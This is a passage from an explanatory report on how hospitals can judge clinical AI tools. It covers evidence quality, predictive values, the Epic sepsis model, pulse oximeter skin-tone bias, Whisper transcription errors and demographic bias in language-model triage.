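| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

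Devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled as devices with one, but much of this difference disappears after adjusting for other device features. One such feature is whether the software is combined with hardware. The recall rate was 12.1% for combined devices and 2.1% for software alone. For a typical combined device with no reported safety problems, Ren's team estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it did not, and the margins of error overlap almost completely. Devices with missing information had an adjusted recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference.

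The two studies also cover many of the same devices, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Together they give a buyer good reason to ask for clinical evidence, but do not establish that a lack of testing caused the recalls. Ren's team also found that the most often reported problem, affecting 12 of the 43 recalled devices, was use that differed from what the manufacturer expected. Problems can therefore arise because people use a device for the wrong task, even if the software works as its makers intended.

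### Computer-aided mammography: widespread before the evidence

In 1998 the FDA approved the first software for computer-aided detection in mammography, after promising studies on test sets of images. The software marked suspicious areas on a mammogram, and the radiologist decided what to do about them. At first fewer than 5% of providers adopted it, according to *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*. In 2002 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying more for mammograms read with the software. By 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare's screening mammograms, and by 2016 more than 92% of US imaging facilities had it.

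The early results from ordinary practice were poor. At seven US facilities that installed the software between 1998 and 2002, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, so about 30 more women in every 1,000 without cancer had a false alarm. The biopsy rate rose by about a fifth, but the cancer detection rate hardly changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms.

A much larger study followed in 2015, covering more than 625,000 mammograms read by 271 radiologists. Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015) reports that the software did not improve any measure of accuracy. By then it cost more than $400 million a year. UCLA Health reports that Medicare stopped paying for it in 2018, twenty years after its approval.

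Radiologists could hardly have learned this from their own work. A radiologist who reads 2,000 screening mammograms a year will see about eight cancers, so they would not notice if the software helped them find one more or led them to miss one. But they would see the software mark some of the cancers they found, which could make it seem useful even if they would have found them all without it.

Some of the evidence was more favorable. The English trial *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* randomly assigned 31,057 women to different reading arrangements and found that one reader with the software performed about as well as two readers without it. If two readers find more cancers than one, this is hard to reconcile with the American results. Perhaps the readers in the trial took more care than radiologists do on an ordinary day. Newer software has also done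 better, as in the Swedish trial described earlier.

### Watson for Oncology: a reputation from another job

In February 2011 IBM's Watson computer beat two champions on the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. IBM then used the Watson name for a medical tool, Watson for Oncology, which it developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to suggest cancer treatments. The quiz had shown that Watson could find short factual answers in a large body of text. But choosing a cancer treatment means weighing a patient's other illnesses, earlier treatments and wishes, and often no single answer is correct.

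Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering trained the product largely on hypothetical patients and their own treatment preferences, instead of on records of how real patients had fared. Its advice therefore reflected the practice of one American hospital. In Bengaluru, India, it agreed with a panel of local specialists in 93% of breast cancer cases. But in 2017 the health news outlet STAT reported that a Danish hospital had dropped it after finding only about 33% agreement.

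In 2018 STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations by its software. In one example, the software suggested giving a patient with severe bleeding a drug that can cause serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this suggestion came from a test, not the care of a real patient.

Dozens of hospitals had adopted the product before any published trial showed that it helped patients live longer or better. The 93% agreement in Bengaluru was not evidence of this either, because software that agrees with doctors will repeat any mistakes they make. IBM sold much of its Watson Health business in 2022.

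### TruDi: adding AI to an established device

TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021, about three years after it went on the market, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the system now used machine learning and called the change "a leap forward". The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a path between two points the surgeon chooses.

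Before the change, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Reuters found that it has since received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, with at least 10 people injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports allege that the system gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. Two patients who had strokes after damage to a major artery are suing. One lawsuit alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in the product as a marketing tool, and that the company accepted a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology.

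Reuters could not verify these allegations, and Acclarent denies them. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said there was no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI had caused any injury. In its view, the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use during an operation where something went wrong.

The FDA's reports cannot settle the dispute. They often lack detail, several may describe the same incident, and the agency warns that they cannot be used alone to assign blame. They also omit the number of operations. Reports per year rose about ninefold after the change, but if surgeons were using TruDi nine times as often, the rate of reports per operation would be the same. Lawsuits and publicity can prompt people to report problems they would once have ignored.

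Surgeons deciding in 2021 whether to trust the new version of TruDi also had little evidence about it. TruDi's record over the previous three years came from a version without machine learning, much as the Therac-20's good record came from a machine with interlocks.

### Is early adoption the riskiest period?

A tool may be most dangerous when it is new if its users trust it from the start. Their expectations then rest on the least evidence, and the recall figures suggest that serious faults tend to surface early. But some users are wary at first. A nurse who has spent years silencing false alarms may expect little from another tool. If she checks everything it does, she may catch its early errors before they reach a patient.

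People who start with high expectations can also lose them abruptly. Lucas and her co-authors argue that a single error ends blind faith in a machine, although better performance can restore some trust. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which people who expected perfection later underestimated an imperfect aid, even when it could have improved their decisions. Errors on easy tasks damage trust the most because people notice them most. In one of these experiments, participants used an aid that was right 75% of the time. Those told its true reliability still underestimated it, while those told 90% estimated it more accurately.

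The loss of trust need not be permanent. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, found that trust fell after a malfunction and recovered as the car drove on without errors. Clear information beforehand could prevent the fall. If a hospital tells staff to expect about five errors in every 100 cases, the first error may therefore alarm them less. However, the 75% experiment suggests that an honest figure does not guarantee accurate expectations.

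The strongest evidence against the claim is that complacency can grow over a long period of reliable service. Zhang's team notes that a failure can then have more severe consequences. The clinic in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients on its Therac-25 before the first overdose there. By the rule of dividing by 3, even 500 patients without an accident could not rule out a rate of one serious accident in every 167 patients. That record is far too short when errors can kill. Staff who have relied on a tool for years may also have lost some of the skill they would need to work without it.

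Expectations are therefore most likely to be wrong during early adoption, but that is not necessarily when patients are in most danger. The danger also depends on how many patients the tool is used for and how much checking remains. Over time, the number of patients tends to rise and the amount of checking tends to fall. The nurses on the imaginary ward may have overestimated their alarm from the first day, but at that point their rounds still protected patients.

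## Finding out what the tool has been shown to do

Once a hospital knows what its staff expect of a tool, it can compare those expectations with the evidence. Most sellers can offer some evidence, but even a sound study may have tested the tool on an easier task than the one the hospital has in mind.

### What each kind of evidence can justify

The table ranks the usual kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

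| Evidence | What good results show | What they can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions and written cases | The tool can answer when someone else has gathered the facts | Testing it further, away from patients |
| Past records from the developer's own hospital | The tool can find a pattern in the kind of data it learned from | Testing it on another hospital's records |
| External validation, on patients from places that took no part in building the tool | The pattern holds elsewhere | Running it on live patients while every existing check continues |
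| Prospective use, following patients as they arrive | The tool copes with real equipment, staff and missing data | The job in the study, with the same human checks |
| Randomized trial with patient outcomes | Patients do better, or no worse, when staff use it | Changing or dropping existing care, as the trial did |

Past records look more complete than they did at the time. A blood result timed at 9:00 may not have reached the system until 11:00, so a tool tested on past records can use it two hours too early. Prospective studies remove this advantage by testing the tool on data as it arrives.

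Randomized trials matter most for tools that help only by changing what staff do. For example, five hospitals used a sepsis alert called TREWS. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that, after statistical adjustment, death rates among 6,877 patients with sepsis were 3.3 percentage points lower when care teams confirmed the alert within three hours. But *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* points out that teams may respond faster to patients who are more obviously ill, or on better-staffed shifts, and both also affect survival. Showing the alert for a random half of patients would separate its effect from the effects of staffing and how obviously ill patients are.

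Not every tool needs such a trial. Doctors already know that timely treatment of diabetic eye disease saves sight, so the buyer of a tool that reads retinal images mainly needs evidence that it is accurate in ordinary clinics. A randomized trial is evidence only for the version and use it tested, as the Tessa case showed.

### How rare the condition is

A buyer can work out how many alarms will be correct from the tool's sensitivity and specificity and the prevalence, which is the share of patients who have the condition:

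positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The tool in the earlier mammogram example had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. If it assessed 1,000 patients, these would be the results:

| | Half are ill | 2% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill | 500 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 450 | 18 |
| False alarms | 50 | 98 |
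| Share of alarms that are correct | 90% | 16% |

A shortcut is to divide the sensitivity by the false alarm rate, here 90% by 10%, to get 9. An alarm multiplies the odds of illness by that number, so odds of 1 to 1 become 9 to 1, and odds of 1 to 49 (2% prevalence) become 9 to 49, a probability of about 16%. The tool would need a specificity of about 98% for half its alarms to be correct at 2% prevalence. A hospital should therefore measure how common the condition is among the patients it plans to use the tool on, instead of accepting the rate in the seller's study.

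### Why performance drops at a new hospital

Researchers often sum up a tool's accuracy as the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect tool has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Prevalence alone does not change the AUC, but several other things do.

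Equipment is one factor that can affect a tool's performance. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) describes a model tested twice on the same 100 slides of thyroid cells. Its AUC was 0.978 with images from a slide scanner and 0.895 with smartphone photographs. Training it on images with varied colors raised the smartphone figure to 0.960, so a developer who knows about the problem can sometimes fix most of it.

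A tool's measured performance also depends on the mix of patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a sepsis model on 198,494 visits to the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham. Its AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home. Few of them had sepsis, and they are comparatively easy to tell apart from very sick people. A hospital that wanted to use the model on its wards would therefore learn little from the overall AUC.

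Hospitals also record and define illness differently. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of those visits under one standard definition and 1.2% under another. With the alarm set to balance misses against false alarms, about 11% of alarms were correct by the first definition and 7% by the second.

The most misleading problem is leakage, in which the tool's input reveals what clinicians already suspect. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and antibiotics. If the model uses those orders, its risk score jumps. When the patient later meets the formal definition of sepsis, the model appears to have predicted it, although the doctor already suspected sepsis and would have learned nothing from the alarm.

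### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, released a sepsis model in 2018. It used a patient's records to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every few minutes. By the time independent researchers published their first test of it in June 2021, 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals were using the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

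For that test, a team at the University of Michigan looked back at 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. They found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic's own documents gave 0.76 to 0.83. These were the results with the alarm set to sound at a score of 6, which was within the range Epic suggested:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
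| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alarms were correct. Of the stays without an alarm, 95% involved no sepsis, only slightly more than the 93% of all stays. Doctors had given timely antibiotics to most of the septic patients the model flagged. The other 183 amounted to about one for every 38 stays with an alarm.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap between the two sets of figures to how Epic built the model. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that mattered less to hospitals and patients.

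#### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had set the alarm threshold too low for ordinary doctors and nurses, and had skipped the tuning needed before real use. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the tool would have missed more than the two-thirds of cases it already missed. It would not have improved the AUC, which covers every possible threshold. The point about tuning is fairer, but it also means that a hospital could not assume Epic's published accuracy would apply before the tool was tuned.

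Epic's best argument, which Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, was that the model would likely have identified the 183 patients, who might otherwise have been missed. Hours matter in sepsis, so finding each of them could be worth 38 bedside checks, if the hospital has the nurses to make them. The study could not establish whether anyone would have acted sooner.

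A later study at the same hospital, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), cast more doubt on the model. It tested the model for leakage on 77,582 stays by discarding the model's later scores.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
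| Only those before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model's predictions were no better than guessing when they were made before clinicians acted. Part of the drop in accuracy may be due to the lack of data early in a stay, but that is also when a warning would be most useful.

Epic responded that other organizations had published on the model's benefits, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Some good evidence of this kind came from MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, where researchers randomly assigned about 600 emergency patients to usual care or to usual care plus an alert that also went to a pharmacist. With the alert, the median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. The trial covered only one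 emergency department, but it suggests that even a mediocre predictor can help if the right person receives the alert and has time to respond.

The usual alternative to the model was not perfect either. At UCHealth in Colorado, the model produced 19% fewer alerts than an older warning score, according to Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. A hospital should compare a new tool with whatever it would otherwise use, though fewer alerts are an advantage only if the tool finds as many sick patients.

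#### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the company switched to an international consensus definition of sepsis. Hospitals can retrain the new version on their own records. As of August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used it, but more than 100 organizations still used the original.

These numbers come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which followed the new version at four health systems and found that it performed better than the old one at all of them. Dutta and colleagues were testing the same version silently at Mass General Brigham. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version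 at three hospitals near Boston without retraining it.

| Study | Visits or stays | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (fixed by the researchers) | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

These results are much better than the first version's in Michigan, but they still overstate the model's performance. The new version gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, and Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. Flagging 60% of the remaining 70% means warning of about 42% of cases in advance.

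The table also counts each patient once, but a nurse has to deal with each alarm. When Tuttle's team judged every score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alarms, instead of 6, for each correct one. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alarms to reduce the burden. But when Tuttle's team simulated eight hours of silence after each alarm, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms blocked later correct ones.

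TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a review of outside tests of Epic's tools up to August 2025, in which the sepsis model had an average AUC of 0.65. Epic replied that most of those tests involved first-generation models. This is a reasonable defense of the new version, but the results still matter to hospitals using the old one.

The new version's results support using it to prompt a nurse or doctor to look at a patient again, but it misses too many cases to justify skipping a round because it has not raised an alert. None of the three studies measured whether patients did better, so they cannot show that it saves lives.

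### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease had strong laboratory results before it reached Thai clinics. One test, reported in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), used 25,326 images from Thailand's own screening programme. But all were "gradable", meaning clear enough to read, so the test could not show what would happen with unclear images.

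Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away, and results could take 10 weeks. Deep learning software could produce a result in 10 minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched and interviewed nurses who used it at 11 clinics.

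Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Clinics told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse thought their eyes looked healthy. The software also needed an internet connection to process each image, and staff at one clinic screened only 10 people in two hours because the connection was slow.

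Rejecting a blurred picture is safer than guessing, but it changes what a sensitivity figure means. Suppose 100 people have eye disease, and the software rejects the pictures of 20 and detects the disease in 90% of the rest. It finds 72 people and misses 8, and the other 20 get a diagnosis only if they make the second trip. If half of them stay at home, 18 people go undiagnosed instead of the 10 a buyer would expect from the 90%.

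During the study, the team changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside patients' records, and only people who needed a referral had to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). The software also let nurses refer patients with clear signs of disease sooner.

A larger study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics and had favorable results. For disease that threatened sight, the software had a sensitivity of 91.4%, against 84.8% for the specialists who checked its work, and specificity was about 95% for both. This is good evidence for using the software in such clinics with a specialist looking at every image, as happened in the study. It is weaker evidence for removing the specialist, partly because the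 researchers excluded people whose eyes the clinic could not photograph.

Google has since licensed the software to partners who aim to provide 6 million screenings in India and Thailand over ten years. Researchers have continued to check it in use. After an Indian eye hospital adopted it, Brant, Yin and colleagues examined about 1% of the photographs (*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, 2025).

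### Language models in real care

Most of the evidence on language models comes from the bottom of the ranking. Science News' *Open wide and say AI, + H2O from fog and more* cites a review in which only 5% of studies of these models in health care used real patient data. Good results on written cases may not carry over to real use. Chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the laboratory but did much worse when volunteers had to describe the problem themselves, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

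One of the largest studies in real care took place at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Penda and OpenAI built a tool called AI Consult that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. The clinician still makes every decision. In 2025 they published a comparison of 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the tool and others did not. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool.

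This is an encouraging result from ordinary, busy clinics, and it supports using a language model to check clinicians' work but not to replace them. For every 100 diagnostic errors that clinicians made without the tool, those with it still made 84. The reviewers also worked from written records, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes, which the tool encouraged. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ clearly between the groups. Penda had also worked hard to get its clinicians to use the tool, so a clinic that merely switched it on might see less benefit.

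Randomized evidence also exists for tools that draft notes from recorded conversations. At UCLA Health, researchers randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two such products or to neither. One product cut the time doctors spent on notes by nearly 10% compared with having neither, while the other made no clear difference. Doctors reported occasional errors that mattered clinically. The trial therefore supports using the better product for first drafts that a doctor reads and corrects, but the gain is small and could disappear if corrections take much longer than expected.

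Both studies left a clinician in charge, as did the first phase of the Utah prescribing pilot. None of this evidence can justify letting a model diagnose or treat patients alone, however well it does on written cases. The models have improved since these studies, so newer ones may make fewer errors, but a hospital would still need to test how its own staff work with them.

### Questions to put to a seller

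AHRQ suggests that clinicians ask about a tool's accuracy, its effect on patients' outcomes and the situations in which it is less reliable. It also advises hospitals to ask for known ways the tool can fail. The cases above suggest some more specific questions:

1. Which version did the study test, and is it the one on sale?
2. Where did the patients come from, and what share of them had the condition?
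3. Who decided which patients had the condition, and by what definition?
4. Does the tool use orders, tests or notes that exist only because a clinician already suspected the problem?
5. How many patients or images did the study leave out, and what happens to such patients in practice?
6. At the setting we would use, how many alarms would our staff get each day, and how many cases would the tool miss?
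7. Who checked the tool's output during the study?
8. Did patients do better, and compared with what?
9. Has any version been the subject of a recall?
10. May we test it on our own patients before we sign, and publish what we find?

The answer to the sixth question is the easiest to use in planning staffing. At the setting in the table above, the revised sepsis model at Mass General Brigham would flag about 21 of every 100 patients who arrived. Two or three of the 100 would have sepsis by the consensus definition, and the model would miss about one patient with sepsis in every 200 arrivals. A hospital can ask its nurses whether they have time for 21 extra checks per 100 arrivals, and who would find the patient the model missed.

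If the seller has no answers, AHRQ advises clinicians to proceed cautiously, watch the tool's output closely and tell colleagues what they notice. A hospital can go further by keeping every existing check until it has its own answers.

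## Checking which patients the tool serves worse

Sellers usually report a tool's accuracy as an average over everyone in a study. A tool can have a good average and still fail one group of patients badly, especially if the group is small. Suppose a hospital tests a tool on 1,000 people who have a disease, and 100 of them belong to one group:

| | People with the disease | Found | Missed | Sensitivity |
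|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 840 | 60 | 93% |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |

The tool misses people in the group six times as often as it misses everyone else, but a buyer who reads only the bottom row will see that it finds 90% of cases. Such a gap can arise without anyone intending it, usually from ordinary decisions about what to measure, how to measure it and whose records to train the tool on.

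### A proxy label: cost in place of need

Developers build a prediction model from past records and a label for each patient, which is the answer the model should have predicted. If the records lack what the developers want to predict, the developers may use a proxy label, which is a substitute that the records do contain.

US health systems use prediction models to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give extra help to people with complex health needs. Insurers record how much each person's care costs, but they have no record of how much care the person needs. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used commercial algorithm that predicted cost. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems had spent less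 on them, and the algorithm gave them lower scores than equally sick White patients. Removing this disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Suppose two people have equally severe heart failure. One sees a cardiologist every two months, and her care costs $15,000 a year. The other cannot get time off work and sees a doctor only when he is very ill, so his care costs $6,000. An algorithm that predicts cost will rank her above him. The prediction may be correct, because his care may well cost less again next year, but it is a mistake to treat predicted cost as a measure of need.

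*Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* points out that an algorithm can serve patients of some races worse even without any information about race. An algorithm's inputs can also reflect access to care. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury helped to predict stroke. These are mainly signs that a person uses a lot of health care, so the model may work less well for people who seldom see a doctor.

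Obermeyer's team studied one algorithm at one academic medical center, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the result may not apply elsewhere. The team later developed a corrected version that was fairer and more accurate. But other developers could easily repeat the mistake, because cost data are convenient and cost looks like a good stand-in for health by some measures of accuracy.

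### A sensor that misreads some patients: pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger and estimates blood oxygen from how much light the blood absorbs. Melanin in darker skin also absorbs some of the light, which can make the reading too high. According to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, researchers first reported problems in people with darker skin nearly 40 years ago.

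The problem drew wide attention in 2020, when Sjoding and colleagues published a comparison of oximeter readings with blood samples in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Among oximeter readings of 92–96%, which seem fairly safe, the blood sample showed a dangerously low oxygen level, below 88%, for about 12% of readings in Black patients and 4% in White patients.

Race is only a rough guide to skin tone. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) therefore measured skin tone with an instrument in 903 intensive care patients in England. They tested five fingertip oximeters that the National Health Service (NHS) had given people with covid to use at home, and compared 11,018 readings with blood samples. At the same true oxygen level, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those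 with light skin.

The NHS told people to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower, and even that small a difference can move many readings above this threshold. Suppose the readings of patients whose true level is 92% average 93.5%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. About 31% of the readings will be 95% or more, falsely reassuring patients. If every reading rises by 1.5 points, about 60% will be.

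The real differences were also large. When a patient's true level was 92% or lower, the five devices read above 94% in 1.2–26.9% of cases for patients with light skin and 7.6–62.2% for patients with dark skin. The gap between the two groups ranged from 5 to 35 percentage points, depending on the device. False alarms were less common in patients with darker skin because readings that are too high trigger fewer alarms.

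The gap could be smaller in people at home, because very sick patients in intensive care often have poor circulation in their fingers, which makes the skin tone bias worse. The study also did not test the more expensive oximeters that hospitals use. Still, the imaginary ward's alarm depended on an oximeter, and if that oximeter had this bias, the alarm could sound later when a patient with dark skin deteriorated. When the nurses still did their rounds, they might have found that patient without the alarm.

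#### What the FDA has done

In 2013 the FDA recommended that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones, but did not require it. Sleep Review reports that only 25% of the FDA's clearance summaries since 2016 contained any term for race, ethnicity or skin color, up from 4.1% before the recommendation. The FDA first warned about accuracy problems in 2021, according to MedTech Dive.

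In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that recommends testing each pulse oximeter on at least 150 people with diverse skin tones. The international standard then in force required only ten people and did not mention skin tone. Undark (2025) reports that makers of oximeters already on sale could submit new accuracy data, which the FDA would aim to review within 30 days. The guidance would not cover oximeters sold as wellness or sporting products, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare*.

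Nearly two years later, the guidance is still a draft. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) is labeled "Not for implementation", and even a final version would not bind manufacturers. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the topic only as "under construction". In October 2026, FDA made finalizing the guidance a second-tier priority for the next fiscal year, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

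The draft may also be too lenient. Martin and colleagues point out that it would accept a difference of 1.5 points between light and dark skin, as large as the biggest average difference they found. Meanwhile, in June 2026, shortly after a revised international standard was published, Medtronic announced FDA clearance for a new oximeter that it had tested on people with the full range of skin tones. A hospital considering any new model should ask how often it misses low oxygen at each skin tone, because the rate of missed cases can differ greatly between skin tones even when the average error is small.

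### Too few examples: skin and chest images

Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error over all the examples. If a group makes up 2% of the examples and the model gets an extra 10 in every 100 of that group's cases wrong, the overall error rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points. Training therefore does little to correct errors that affect only that group.

Collections of skin photographs have long contained few pictures of dark skin. In 2022 Daneshjou and colleagues tested three models on 656 photographs of skin conditions confirmed by laboratory tests. The models performed worse on dark skin than on light skin, but further training on these more varied photographs closed the gap. Dermatologists who judged the photographs by eye also did worse on dark skin. A developer who collects more photographs of dark skin and asks dermatologists to label them by eye could therefore introduce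 new errors for the patients the photographs were meant to help.

Models that read chest X-rays show a similar pattern. In 2020 Larrazabal and colleagues varied the share of women in a model's training images and found that it did worse on whichever sex had fewer images. A year later, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that models were more likely to label sick patients healthy if they were female, Black, Hispanic, under 20 or insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. A shortage of training images cannot fully explain this, since a large share of them came from women. The labels came from radiologists' past reports, which may have missed more disease in some groups.

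Developers can reduce such gaps, but Yang and colleagues found in 2024 that corrections that made a model fairer at one hospital often did not make it fairer at others. All these models are now old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current products. They still give a buyer good reason to ask how many patients from each group the training and test images included, and to repeat the test locally.

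### Speech and language: invented text in Whisper transcripts

Software that drafts notes from recorded visits first has to turn speech into text, and some products use OpenAI's Whisper for this. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a news report that Nabla, which is built on Whisper, had transcribed more than 7 million visits.

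The transcription software Whisper sometimes adds fluent sentences that nobody said. In one recording, a speaker described falling ill with a virus, and the transcript added that the speaker had taken "Hyperactivated Antibiotics". *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the software in spring 2023 on 13,140 short recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a comparison group without it. The transcripts contained invented text for 1.7% of the recordings from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the comparison group. About 38% of the inventions were potentially harmful, such as made-up illnesses, relationships or acts of violence.

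Pauses probably explain part of the difference. Recordings of people with aphasia had no detectable voice for 41% of their length, compared with 15% for the other speakers, and invented passages were more common in recordings with longer pauses. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that very old people and those speaking a second language could face the same problem. The rate for the comparison group matters too, because if a visit consisted of 100 such recordings, its transcript would contain one or two invented passages on average for a patient in either group.

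Whisper has improved since then. By December 2023, only 12 of the 187 recordings that had produced inventions still did. But it continues to invent text when nobody is speaking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which a later version produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) measured 87% for the same version on a different set of sounds, and an experimental correction cut this to 27%. These rates would greatly overestimate how often Whisper invents text in ordinary conversation, but a visit includes silences while a doctor examines the patient or types.

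Mei's team compared Whisper with five other services, using transcripts from October 2023. They found invented text in the transcripts of 56 recordings, all produced by Whisper, and 53 of those recordings came from people with aphasia. The usual measure of transcription quality, the word error rate, can hide this problem. It is the number of words the software replaced, inserted or left out, divided by the number of words spoken, so a harmless repeated word can count the same as an invented drug name.

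An average for everyone with aphasia can also mislead. Across the six services, the word error rate was about 7% for people without aphasia, 12% for those with the mildest type and 31% for those with the most severe. Whisper ranked third of the six for the mildest type and last for the most severe, though its last place is uncertain because only 12 speakers had the most severe type. A clinic that treats stroke patients should still test a product on its own patients' speech before trusting a general ranking.

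### Wording and stated identity: tests of language models

Researchers can test a language model by changing one detail about a patient, such as race, and keeping the rest of the case the same. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. The models' recommendations differed by race, housing, income and LGBTQIA+ identity in ways that had no medical justification.

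In *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), three models also changed how urgently they told patients to seek care when the prompt stated the patient's socioeconomic status. The changes were protective, apparently because the models made assumptions about the patient's access to care. The models seldom mentioned this in their reasoning, and telling them to avoid the bias did not remove it. A ZIP code alone reliably changed the advice of only one model, Gemini Flash. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) found that merely asking in a different language changed a model's advice, because the model assumed the patient lived somewhere else.

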